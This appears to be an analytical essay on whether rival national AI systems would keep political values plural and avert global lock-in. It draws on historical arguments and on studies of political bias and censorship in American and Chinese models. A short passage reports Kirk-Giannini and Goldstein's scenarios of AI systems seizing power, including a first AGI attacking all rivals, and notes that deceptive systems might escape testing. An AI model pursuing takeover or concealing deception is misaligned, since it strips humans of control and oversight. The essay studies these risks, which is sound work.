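# Would Rival National AI Systems Keep Political Values Plural? How to Judge the Safeguard Against Global Lock-in

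## What lock-in means and what rival AI systems are supposed to prevent

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs a society and neither its members nor outsiders can change it any longer. Global lock-in is value lock-in that covers the whole world, so that no society with other values remains. Some researchers think advanced AI could make both possible, because a government that ran its army, police and ministries on software that reliably carried out its orders would no longer depend on the people who have brought down governments in the past. The United States, China, European countries and a growing number of other countries are backing AI systems of their own. If AI could make a political order permanent, would having these separate systems stop one order from spreading across the world?

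### How AI could make values permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the argument at length in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their three claims concern what would be feasible with AGI, and hardly at all what is likely.

They first claim that AGI could preserve a detailed statement of values without loss. Writing preserves less detail, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology raises. An AI system that had learned a group's values in depth could answer such questions. Because the system is digital, its owners can keep many copies and go by the majority. The chance that random damage changes the result then falls exponentially with the number of copies. The stored values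 could be almost anything, from democratic decision-making to reverence for one religion.

The second claim is that institutions built on AGI could carry out those values competently and faithfully. Rulers today must delegate to people who have wishes of their own. AI systems might drift too, since they have to learn about a changing world and the learning could alter their goals. To prevent this, Finnveden and his co-authors propose starting a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard question comes up, having copies with little exposure to the world supervise those with more, and putting decisions to a vote among copies with different backgrounds. A very cautious institution could even halt philosophy and technological progress. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which restates the argument, the philosopher William MacAskill compares reloading the original system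 to a Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the Constitution means.

Third, they claim that such an institution could prevent disruption if it started with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run more loyal AI systems than there are people, and use them to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power. They think this would be affordable. In 2022, a customer could rent eight advanced AI chips, with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's, for about $10 an hour.

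The paper calls the claims about preservation and disruption solid. It is less sure of the second claim, because it cannot rule out every source of drift and because nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. That may be right, but it would hardly help anyone living under the regime. The regime also would not need to be able to last a million years from its first day. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

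### What unsettled past regimes

No regime has gone long without changing, which seems to be evidence against lock-in. In reply, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list what destabilized past governments and ask whether the same causes would continue to do so.

Foreign intervention is first on the list. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime without using force. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because richer and happier societies existed elsewhere. AI does not remove this pressure by itself, but a world government would. A technology that made defence far cheaper than attack would remove some of it. MacAskill points out that such a technology could freeze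 a balance of power among several states without any of them winning.

Rulers also die, and their successors may think differently. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect, finding that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. AI could remove this source of change, whatever its size. Software does not age, and a ruler could leave power to a system trained to judge as he would. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

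New technology and new forms of social organisation have also changed values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. AI would probably speed up such changes at first. They would stop once society had made every major invention, and they might stop mattering earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a weak faction overtake it.

The last cause is internal revolt. A coup needs soldiers who join it or stand aside, and a regime with automated security forces has no such soldiers. More generally, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from people. A popular uprising against loyal forces would fail if the gap in power were wide enough.

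A government could deal with succession and revolt inside its own borders without dominating other countries, but this would not eliminate its neighbours, their inventions, or the example of how they live. The hope is that rival AI systems would keep other powers in existence. As long as they exist, the starting condition for the third claim of *AGI and Lock-in* is not met, and some outside pressure for change survives.

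### Two kinds of pluralism

Pluralism between states exists when different states live by different political values. Pluralism within a state exists when people under one government can hold, voice and act on different political values. Either can exist without the other. If the world had three states, and each permitted only its own doctrine and taught it through its own AI system, three sets of political values would survive, but no citizen could choose among them. A single world government that held free elections would have no pluralism between states but a good deal within. Finnveden and his co-authors allow for something like this when they note that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let its population change the system by voting.

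Rival national systems directly affect only pluralism between states. They do nothing to stop a government from locking in its own population, and MacAskill expects that individual countries could achieve such lock-in without a global hegemon. It would last indefinitely if the country later became the hegemon or could keep a stable share of world power.

The three closed states also show why the definition of lock-in matters. They do not amount to global lock-in as defined above, because societies with different values remain. But they may well count as what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much-reduced set and become very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. That set can have three members, as it would here. This definition depends on how likely actors are to change, whereas others depend on whether they are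 able to. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* had described lock-in as a state in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it requires specifying who has which options. MacAskill adds that rulers may be able to change course but never do so. The effect on the people they rule is much the same as if the rulers were unable to change.

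### How a model comes to express political values

AI can affect political values in two ways. A state can use it to enforce a political order, as in the scenarios above, or citizens can take their opinions from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that, where persuasive AI is widespread, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they use most. If citizens take their opinions from AI, it matters where the values a language model expresses come from. They have four main sources.

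Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. The result, called a base model, reproduces the outlooks common in that writing. The developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it good answers and reward the responses they prefer. The people who write the examples and set the rewards decide what the assistant treats as balanced, what it refuses and whom it defends.

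Filters are a separate layer of software that blocks certain questions or answers, so one model can behave differently for different customers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the American company Anthropic sells the same model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations and some business customers. Those safeguards are not political, but a government could require similar filters on political subjects. Finally, the company that runs a service can start every conversation with system instructions, usually hidden from the user, that set the assistant's role and the subjects it should avoid. Filters and instructions are quick to change, so an assistant's political behaviour can shift overnight without new training.

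Researchers disagree about how much the text and post-training each contribute. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base model with the finished assistant for seven open-weight models (models whose internal parameters the developer publishes, so that others can run and alter them). They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers were consistent. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The clearest case was Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its base model showed no significant leaning for or against China, while the assistant favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

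That is good evidence that post-training can create a national leaning that the test could not find in the base model, but weaker evidence that the text contributes nothing. The models were small, and Bladon and Bent concede that base models may hold leanings that a forced choice between two countries does not reveal. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found left-leaning material over-represented in all the training datasets it examined, and a strong correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models. The correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through post-training.

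The two findings are compatible, since one concerns sides taken between countries and the other political stances more generally. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also suggests that bias comes from both the original training and later stages. What it classes as deep bias came mostly from the original training and hardly changed afterwards. Shallow bias rose from 8% to 25% when developers trained the model on example answers, and kept growing in the later stages. A country that post-trains a foreign base model can therefore probably change much of what its citizens hear from the model, though some leanings that the country did not choose would probably remain.

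### Who is building national systems

A national AI system is an AI model, together with the chips, data and services it needs, built or controlled in one country or bloc. Many writers call this sovereign AI. Reuben Steiger's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?*, published in The Contrarian, describes sovereign AI as the effort to bring chips, data centres, models and decisions inside a nation's borders. Where people live already limits which AI systems they can use. Steiger notes that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran.

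American companies lead in the number of major models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts twelve that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between 7 October and 18 November 2026. Alibaba, a Chinese company, launched Qwen4-Max in the same weeks. DeepSeek is another leading Chinese developer, and France has Mistral.

Many other governments have joined them. Kim's (2026) survey for ZDNet Korea, *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, lists Switzerland's Apertus, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon, three competing teams in South Korea, Japan's GENIAC programme and a Canadian plan to invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the developer Cohere. India is supporting twenty model projects, one of which produced EKA-1, a model focused on India's languages, for $10–12 million in research and development. In Saudi Arabia, the head of HUMAIN says the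 company will own its entire system from December (Arab News, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*), though so far this is only the company's own claim.

Kim also cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries as of June 2026. Only 21 were training a model from scratch, though that was more than double the number at the end of 2024. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds a wide gap between ambition and capacity, with many efforts short of clear funding and technical expertise.

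Few of these governments set out to keep the world's political values plural. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* reports that Chile and Taiwan want cultural autonomy, France and Brazil are building regulatory oversight, and Britain hopes for growth and national security. Germany's publicly funded project does aim to produce a model that reflects European values. Elsewhere, any political diversity will mostly be a by-product of industrial and security policies, and governments may not preserve it when it conflicts with those policies.

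### Four conditions

For rival systems to prevent global lock-in, four things have to be true.

1. The systems differ in the political values they express and serve. If American, Chinese and European models gave much the same answers and enforced much the same rules, it would not matter how many there were.
2. They are independent of one another. Systems that share chips, training text or a common ancestor are open to a common cause, a shared source or event that pushes several of them toward the same outcome at once.
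3. They keep their users, and the states behind them keep enough power to resist coercion. A national model that citizens abandon for a foreign one preserves very little, and a state that a stronger rival can overpower may lose its values along with its independence.
4. The order that the rivals settle into stays open to change. Otherwise the contest could end in the world of three closed states, with no single winner and no way out for the people inside.

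## The argument that rival states protect political diversity

The argument for rival national AI systems extends an older belief that many states protect people better than one. In the eighteenth century, David Hume, Edward Gibbon and Immanuel Kant all preferred a Europe of separate states to a single empire. Bryan Caplan has since applied similar reasoning to totalitarian government.

1. With advanced AI, a government could make its values permanent wherever it rules.
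2. One set of values can therefore become permanent worldwide only if one government comes to rule everywhere, or if all the separate governments adopt the same values.
3. Countries with AI systems of their own are harder to conquer or pressure, and their systems serve different values.
4. Independent societies also help to keep one another open to change. They take in dissenters, show that other ways of living are possible, restrain their neighbours and try out different institutions. If one of them goes wrong, the others remain.
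5. Several rival AI systems therefore make global lock-in less likely than one dominant system would.

The conclusion is only comparative, so someone who accepts it can still think global lock-in probable and expect many governments to lock in their own populations. Whether national AI systems really differ and can withstand pressure depends on present-day technology and power. The claim that independent societies keep one another open to change rests on a longer record.

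### Refuge for dissenters

People who oppose a government can leave if there is somewhere to go. Gibbon, the English historian of Rome, thought that having nowhere to flee made the empire's tyranny worse. In a 1776 passage reprinted by the publisher Liberty Fund, he describes the emperor's victim as equally helpless in the senate, on a barren Greek island and on the Danube frontier: "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." Five years later, his *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* extended the idea to whole societies. If invaders overran Europe as far as the Atlantic, he wrote, ten thousand ships could carry the survivors to America, where European institutions were already established.

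The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* gives a modern version of this argument, in which people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". In this version, the ability to leave also puts pressure on governments, because one that loses residents has a reason to change its policies.

Refuge abroad can help prevent lock-in because exiles keep ideas alive and sometimes bring them home. John Locke spent much of the 1680s in the Dutch Republic and published his defence of limited government after he returned to England. But refuge preserves whatever exiles believe, including ideas hostile to political diversity. Lenin returned to Russia from Switzerland in 1917 and founded a one-party state.

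AI could make escape harder, since a government with automated surveillance might identify people who plan to leave. It could also partly substitute for escape by letting citizens hear other political views from a foreign AI model, although governments and the companies that run the models can both prevent this.

### The example of other societies

A closed regime also has to deal with what its people know about life elsewhere. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) makes this central to its case against world government. In an extract on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan describes a "totalitarian dilemma". A totalitarian regime lasts only if it solves the problem of succession, so it has good reason to shield its future leaders from foreign influences that might weaken their faith. But a regime that does this falls dangerously behind its rivals, and to keep up it must let some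 of its future leaders see the outside world.

A world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with, and its future leaders would have no other society to admire. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement toward world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

AI could be such a technology. If AI systems did the research and filled the important posts, a regime could keep up with its rivals even if its human officials knew little about those rivals. Foreign examples would then have much less effect than they had on the Soviet elite. They would still matter while people run the ministries and the army, which may be the period when a regime either secures itself or fails to.

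Caplan also gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, according to Econlib (2008). He admits that this involves guesswork, and the estimate dates from well before today's language models. It is useful mainly as evidence that a critic of world government can take the worst outcome seriously without thinking it likely.

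### Restraint and experiment

Hume (1742), in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, explains in more detail how separate states limit one another. He thought nothing favoured learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states" linked by commerce and policy. Such states try to outdo each other, but Hume put more weight on how small territories limit both power and authority.

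He argues that power is easier to abuse in a large country. The ruler can mistreat one province at a time without alarming the rest, whereas in a small country everyone hears of an injustice at once. Each province is also afraid to revolt because it does not know what the others will do. And subjects tend to revere a king they never see up close.

Hume used "authority" to mean the hold that a great reputation has over people's minds. He argued that neighbouring states are jealous of one another and do not accept each other's opinions on trust. The French were devoted to Descartes's philosophy until other nations found its weak points, and Newton's theory faced its toughest scrutiny outside England.

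Only the argument about authority applies well to rival AI powers. The United States and China are enormous, and Hume used China to show what happens inside a large state. He wrote that the authority of Confucius spread across the whole empire and nobody had the courage to dispute it. On his reasoning, if the world were divided into two or three AI blocs, a doctrine would stop at the border between blocs, but each bloc would tend toward absolute government at home.

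Hume also gives an example in which political borders did not protect diversity. Medieval Europe had many rulers, but the Catholic Church, which he calls "one large state within itself", supplied learning in all their territories, and the schools taught only Aristotle's philosophy. National AI systems would be in a similar position if they were trained on the same text or descended from the same model.

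Gibbon thought that rivalry improved the conduct of rulers as well. In the Europe of his day, which had twelve kingdoms, three respectable republics and many smaller states, "the mutual influence of fear and shame" restrained tyranny. He does not explain how. Presumably a king who ruined his subjects would be weaker in the next war, and other courts would despise him. The fear would fade if AI systems did most of the work and the fighting, because a ruler could then ruin his subjects without becoming much weaker.

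Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), likewise preferred separate states to a universal monarchy. He believed that laws lose force as a government extends its reach, so a universal monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. But if software enforces the laws, a government's control need not weaken with distance, and the despotism might never collapse. Kant also wanted rules to limit the rivalry between states, so he proposed a federation in which they would remain independent but agree to keep the peace.

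Separate states also act as parallel experiments. Gibbon observed that under Rome the happiness of a hundred million people depended on one or two men, who might be children. With many states, an able ruler could govern one while incompetent rulers governed others. Hume noted that countries could learn from the results. For example, seeing French plays made the English ashamed of their own indecent ones, and the French began to find their own theatre too soft. The same might happen with political institutions if governments are free and willing to copy what works elsewhere.

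Refuge, example and experiment all depend on contact between societies. A country that blocks foreign models, websites and travellers keeps its AI system separate, but it cuts its people off from most of the benefits claimed in the historical argument. Yet contact also exposes countries to the same influences, which can make them more alike. The states that Hume admired traded and argued constantly, but no common authority told them what to think.

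### The argument applied to AI

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects, applies these ideas to a world with AGI. In a multipolar world several actors hold comparable power, while in a unipolar world one actor holds decisive power. The first risk the post raises about a unipolar world is that values much of humanity rejects could be locked in. It also argues that a single organisation would stagnate, reward ruthless people for fighting their way to the top, and be a single point of failure. Such an organisation would probably devote fewer resources to testing its AI systems than many separate developers would, so a deceptive system could more easily escape notice.

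Rival national systems would bring only some of these benefits. The post describes the multipolar extreme as a network of people, institutions and AI agents that cooperate without central control. A world where a few governments have nationalised AI projects lies somewhere in the middle. Each project would still be a single point of failure for its own country, and ambitious people would fight to control it.

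The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a similar preference, but for a different reason: they worry that AI systems with goals of their own will take power from humans altogether. They ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) will shape the future, and call this question the polarity problem.

In a thought experiment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, the law of large numbers implies that about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would usually do better in the second case, because some powerful systems would advocate for them. Even if most systems were hostile, humans might have some influence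 within a coalition, as small states often do in alliances.

The benefit of having many systems depends largely on how many aligned ones humans need as advocates. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 65%, compared with 10% for a single winner. But if humans needed at least three aligned systems to protect them, the probability would be only about 7%, slightly worse than with a single winner. In a very large population of such systems, about a tenth would almost certainly be aligned, so the outcome would depend on whether that tenth could protect anyone.

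The thought experiment also assumes that the systems do not all succeed or fail together. If every developer used the same flawed training method, there could still be a 90% chance that no system was aligned, however many they built. The political values of rival systems could be correlated in the same way.

### Insurance against one bad outcome

The last mechanism is insurance. If one society loses the ability to change its values, others may still be able to change theirs. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this insurance depends on the national AI systems being independent of each other. Suppose there are three such systems, each with a 30% chance of closing, meaning that the society it serves can no longer change its values.

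If the three chances are independent, the probability that all three close is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The probability that none closes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the probability that at least one closes is 65.7%.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a flaw in software that all three use, closes all of them in 15% of cases. Each system still has a 30% chance of closing overall, so its chance in the remaining 85% of cases is about 17.6%. All three then close in 15% of cases through the common cause and in about 0.5% by coincidence, for a total of about 15.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of systems.

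| Number of systems (invented figures) | All close, if independent | At least one closes, if independent | All close, with a common cause | At least one closes, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% | 17.6% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 65.7% | 15.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 97.2% | 15.0% | 87.8% |

The protection that several systems offer depends mostly on their independence. With three systems, the common cause makes total closure almost six times as likely, although no single system is riskier. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the risk of total closure cannot fall below the 15% chance that the common cause closes them all. A government that wants to guard against total closure would therefore gain more from removing a shared weakness than from paying for a fourth or fifth system that also has it.

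Having more systems also makes it more likely that at least one society closes, and with ten independent systems this is almost certain. The average share of systems that close is 30% in every row. If each system served the same number of people, having more of them would therefore not reduce the expected number of people living under a closed order. It would make it less likely that every system closes and more likely that only some do.

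That exchange is worth making if losing the last open society would be much worse than losing one among several. There are good reasons to think so, since a surviving open society can take in exiles, set an example and perhaps help a closed society to change. But if AI made closed societies permanent, outsiders could no longer help to open them, and having rival states would protect only the people in societies that stayed open.

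All three societies could also close around different values, as in the earlier example. The calculation counts that outcome as total closure, although it is not global lock-in. The calculation also leaves out conquest. A closed state that overran its neighbours would close them too, and having more systems makes it more likely that one of them serves such a state. The 30% is also unlikely to stay fixed, since rivalry could lower it by restraining rulers or raise it by putting countries on a war footing.

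### War, haste and first strikes

Gibbon counted Europe's wars among its advantages, describing them as "temperate and undecisive contests" that kept its armies in practice. The wars of the French Revolution began eleven years after he published this, and Europe fought with few breaks until 1815. The rivalry he credited with restraining tyrants also produced these wars, and nuclear weapons have since made wars on that scale far more dangerous.

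Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept a version of this objection. They say that long, fruitless warfare between AI systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty", even if many of the systems were aligned. They concede that if such conflict were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single winner. They tentatively prefer several systems, and their preference grows stronger as lasting conflict becomes less likely.

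Rivalry also encourages haste. Two governments might both prefer to spend another year testing a powerful system, but neither will wait if it expects the other to go ahead. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* calls such situations multipolar traps, in which everyone ends up worse off by pursuing their own interest. If haste produced an AI system that nobody could control, it could end every political order at once.

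Haste and war can also push rival states in the same direction. Governments under the same pressure may skip the same safety tests. During the First World War, Britain, France, Germany and the United States all restricted what their citizens could print, although they fought on different sides. A severe AI rivalry could similarly push open societies toward secrecy and central control at the same time.

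The risk of a first strike does not clearly support either side of the argument. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* counts it as a danger of unipolar plans, because countries that believed a rival was about to achieve total dominance might attack first. The danger is therefore greatest when there are several powers and one of them seems about to win. Fear of rivals also drives the attack in a model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, where the first AGI attacks every potential rival as soon as it can, before any of them can interfere with its plans. More than one power survives only if a rival completes its defences in time. The model assumes, rather than finds, that the first system attacks and that nobody can bargain. But these assumptions identify what a stable rivalry would need: defences that work and some way for rivals to reach agreements.

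A separate objection concerns technologies that a divided world could not control. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Rival states would struggle to keep such a technology out of everyone's hands, but a single authority might manage it. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) made the general point that "there are also risks of anarchy", in reply to a colleague's warning about powerful government.

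Caplan answers that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could easily bring about the greater threat of totalitarianism. Nobody can compare the two dangers with much confidence, since neither a black ball nor a totalitarian world government has ever existed. But states could take a middle course by agreeing to control one dangerous technology, and even to inspect each other's laboratories, while keeping their own constitutions and AI systems. This is closer to Kant's federation than to a world government, and it would preserve most of the political diversity that rivalry is meant to protect. It might fail if the technology were so cheap that any small group could make it, because enforcement would then require close surveillance in every country.

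### Values that may not deserve preserving

Keeping political values plural will preserve some bad ones. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists as one drawback of a multipolar world that the United States could lose a chance it might now have to lock in Enlightenment values worldwide if China caught up. Someone who is sure that liberty and toleration are right may wonder why the world should preserve governments that reject both.

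One reason is that people have often been sure of views that were wrong. When Gibbon praised the laws and manners of Europe and its colonies, Britain, France, Spain, Portugal and the Dutch Republic all held slaves in their colonies. If any of these powers had made its values permanent then, acceptance of slavery would have been among them. But rivalry between the five did not prevent slavery, and probably encouraged it, because each wanted the wealth its competitors were getting from it. Slavery ended because enslaved people revolted, most successfully in Haiti, and because campaigners in Britain and elsewhere were free to argue against it.

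Enlightenment values include free speech and elections, which allow people to change their minds, so a world that locked in only those procedures would remain open in most other respects. But people would have to trust whoever imposed them. A power strong enough to guarantee elections everywhere could also stop holding them, and its control would attract the ruthless competitors that *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns about.

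The objection is more convincing when it concerns people who live under a cruel government. They suffer for a diversity that mainly benefits others, and if AI has made revolt and escape impossible, they may suffer permanently. The case for pluralism depends mostly on societies that admit dissenters, learn from their neighbours and can still revise their own values, so it does not require anyone to accept this suffering on their behalf. A regime that does none of these things may help restrain a stronger rival, but its survival otherwise contributes very little, and helping it build its own AI system would make life worse for its people.

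## Measuring whether national AI systems differ in political values

Rival systems can keep political values plural only if they differ in those values, which some governments now regulate, China most extensively. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the country's Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could sway public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In 2024, 238 services were registered. The United States has set political requirements only for models that its government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government"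 directs federal agencies to buy language models that seek the truth and stay ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but it prescribes no political outlook.

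A rule may change a model a lot or hardly at all, so researchers have to question the models themselves. Their results depend heavily on how they ask.

### How researchers compare models

One method is to give models questionnaires written for people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two such questionnaires. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements on themes such as care, loyalty and authority. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Haslett and colleagues then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched the patterns of Chinese and American respondents.

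A survey lets researchers compare AI systems directly with real populations, but only on the subjects it covers. The World Values Survey asks about political regimes, but Chinese answers to some of those questions are missing, so Haslett and colleagues left them out. Their study therefore tests general morals and barely covers who should rule.

Models also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which can look like an opinion. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by writing every statement in two opposite forms. One said that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it, and the other swapped "preserve" and "undermine". A model with a real position has to accept one and reject the other. If it accepts both, its average score is zero.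 Mistral's model was the most inclined to agree, and it scored as neutral. Alibaba's Qwen still leaned toward China, although its score changed as much with the wording as Mistral's did.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden, in the official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The first request is closer to ordinary chatbot use than a survey is, and it does not mention opinions, which may make a model less likely to present itself as neutral. But a warm description of a president is only indirect evidence of political values, because it may reflect his fame more than his policies. Each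 model also judges its own writing, so bias in the judgment is hard to separate from bias in the description.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, came closer still to everyday use. They sent each of four models 36,000 requests for texts such as letters, novel plots and report outlines on 60 issues from American and Chinese news. A fifth model sorted the results by how far they supported or criticised the subject. This method can show which side a text takes, but it misses subtler differences in emphasis.

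All these methods work best when a model answers, but Pan and Xu also recorded refusals. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each for most of them, and also recorded the length of the answers and which ones were completely wrong. Wrong answers matter because a model can suppress information without refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu questioned the models through the developer interface, so their counts leave out some of what ordinary users encounter. For instance, Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes erased a whole conversation after a sensitive question.

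A model's general opinions may also be a poor guide to its decisions. Barmettler (2026) tested this in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* using two sources from Swiss politics. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates and that 184 members of the lower house from the main parties had completed. The second was 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Barmettler gave leading models the official summary of each proposal and told them to vote yes or no. Because a vote is a decision on a specific measure, it is a better guide to how a model might behave in a government office. But the models may have read about the results during training, and Swiss referendums don't cover questions such as whether China should allow opposition parties.

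### Where American and Chinese models differ

The largest differences concern the Chinese state. When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No version of OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely wrong answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models, so it withheld more than its refusal rate shows.

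Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese models might be weaker, or trained on text from which censors had already removed the facts. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general weakness. The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored training text mattered, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Deliberate compliance with the rules therefore probably explains part of the gap.

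The study cannot prove this, because it compares existing models without changing them. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that the rules increased censorship, but ChatGLM also grew out of academic research, which may have made it more open. Most of the models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the models people use now.

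Studies of what models write find the same split. Buyl and colleagues compared American models writing in English with Chinese models writing in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Lim and Röttger found some of the widest gaps between American and Chinese models on the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet, censorship of entertainment and cyber-espionage.

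Guey and colleagues measured how the gap varies by subject. Their scale runs from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). The table gives the average for five American and five Chinese models, combining answers in English and Mandarin.

| Subject | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the dollar and the BRICS countries | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
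| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| China's Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

American and Chinese models both took a position closer to China's on the dollar. They differed most on Taiwan, followed by Xinjiang and the South China Sea, where the Chinese government considers its sovereignty at stake.

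All five Chinese models leaned toward China overall, with an average of −0.75, while the American models leaned toward the United States by an average of only +0.12. Google's Gemini leaned slightly toward China, though by too little to rule out chance. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the leaning of Chinese models. But they tested mostly one model per developer, so they could not separate the effect of a country from the effect of particular companies.

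### Where they agree

On general morals, the results were almost the reverse. All twenty models that Haslett and colleagues tested answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to American respondents was on average .30 higher than to Chinese respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only .03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, at about .285 and .315 respectively.

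A few questions account for much of the gap. Both the models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire gives weaker evidence about which population a model resembles, because it separates Chinese and American respondents poorly. The Chinese respondents' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people. Still, the models leaned toward the Americans far more strongly than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey questions do separate the two populations, but five of the twenty models refused to answer some of them, so the main comparison excludes those models.

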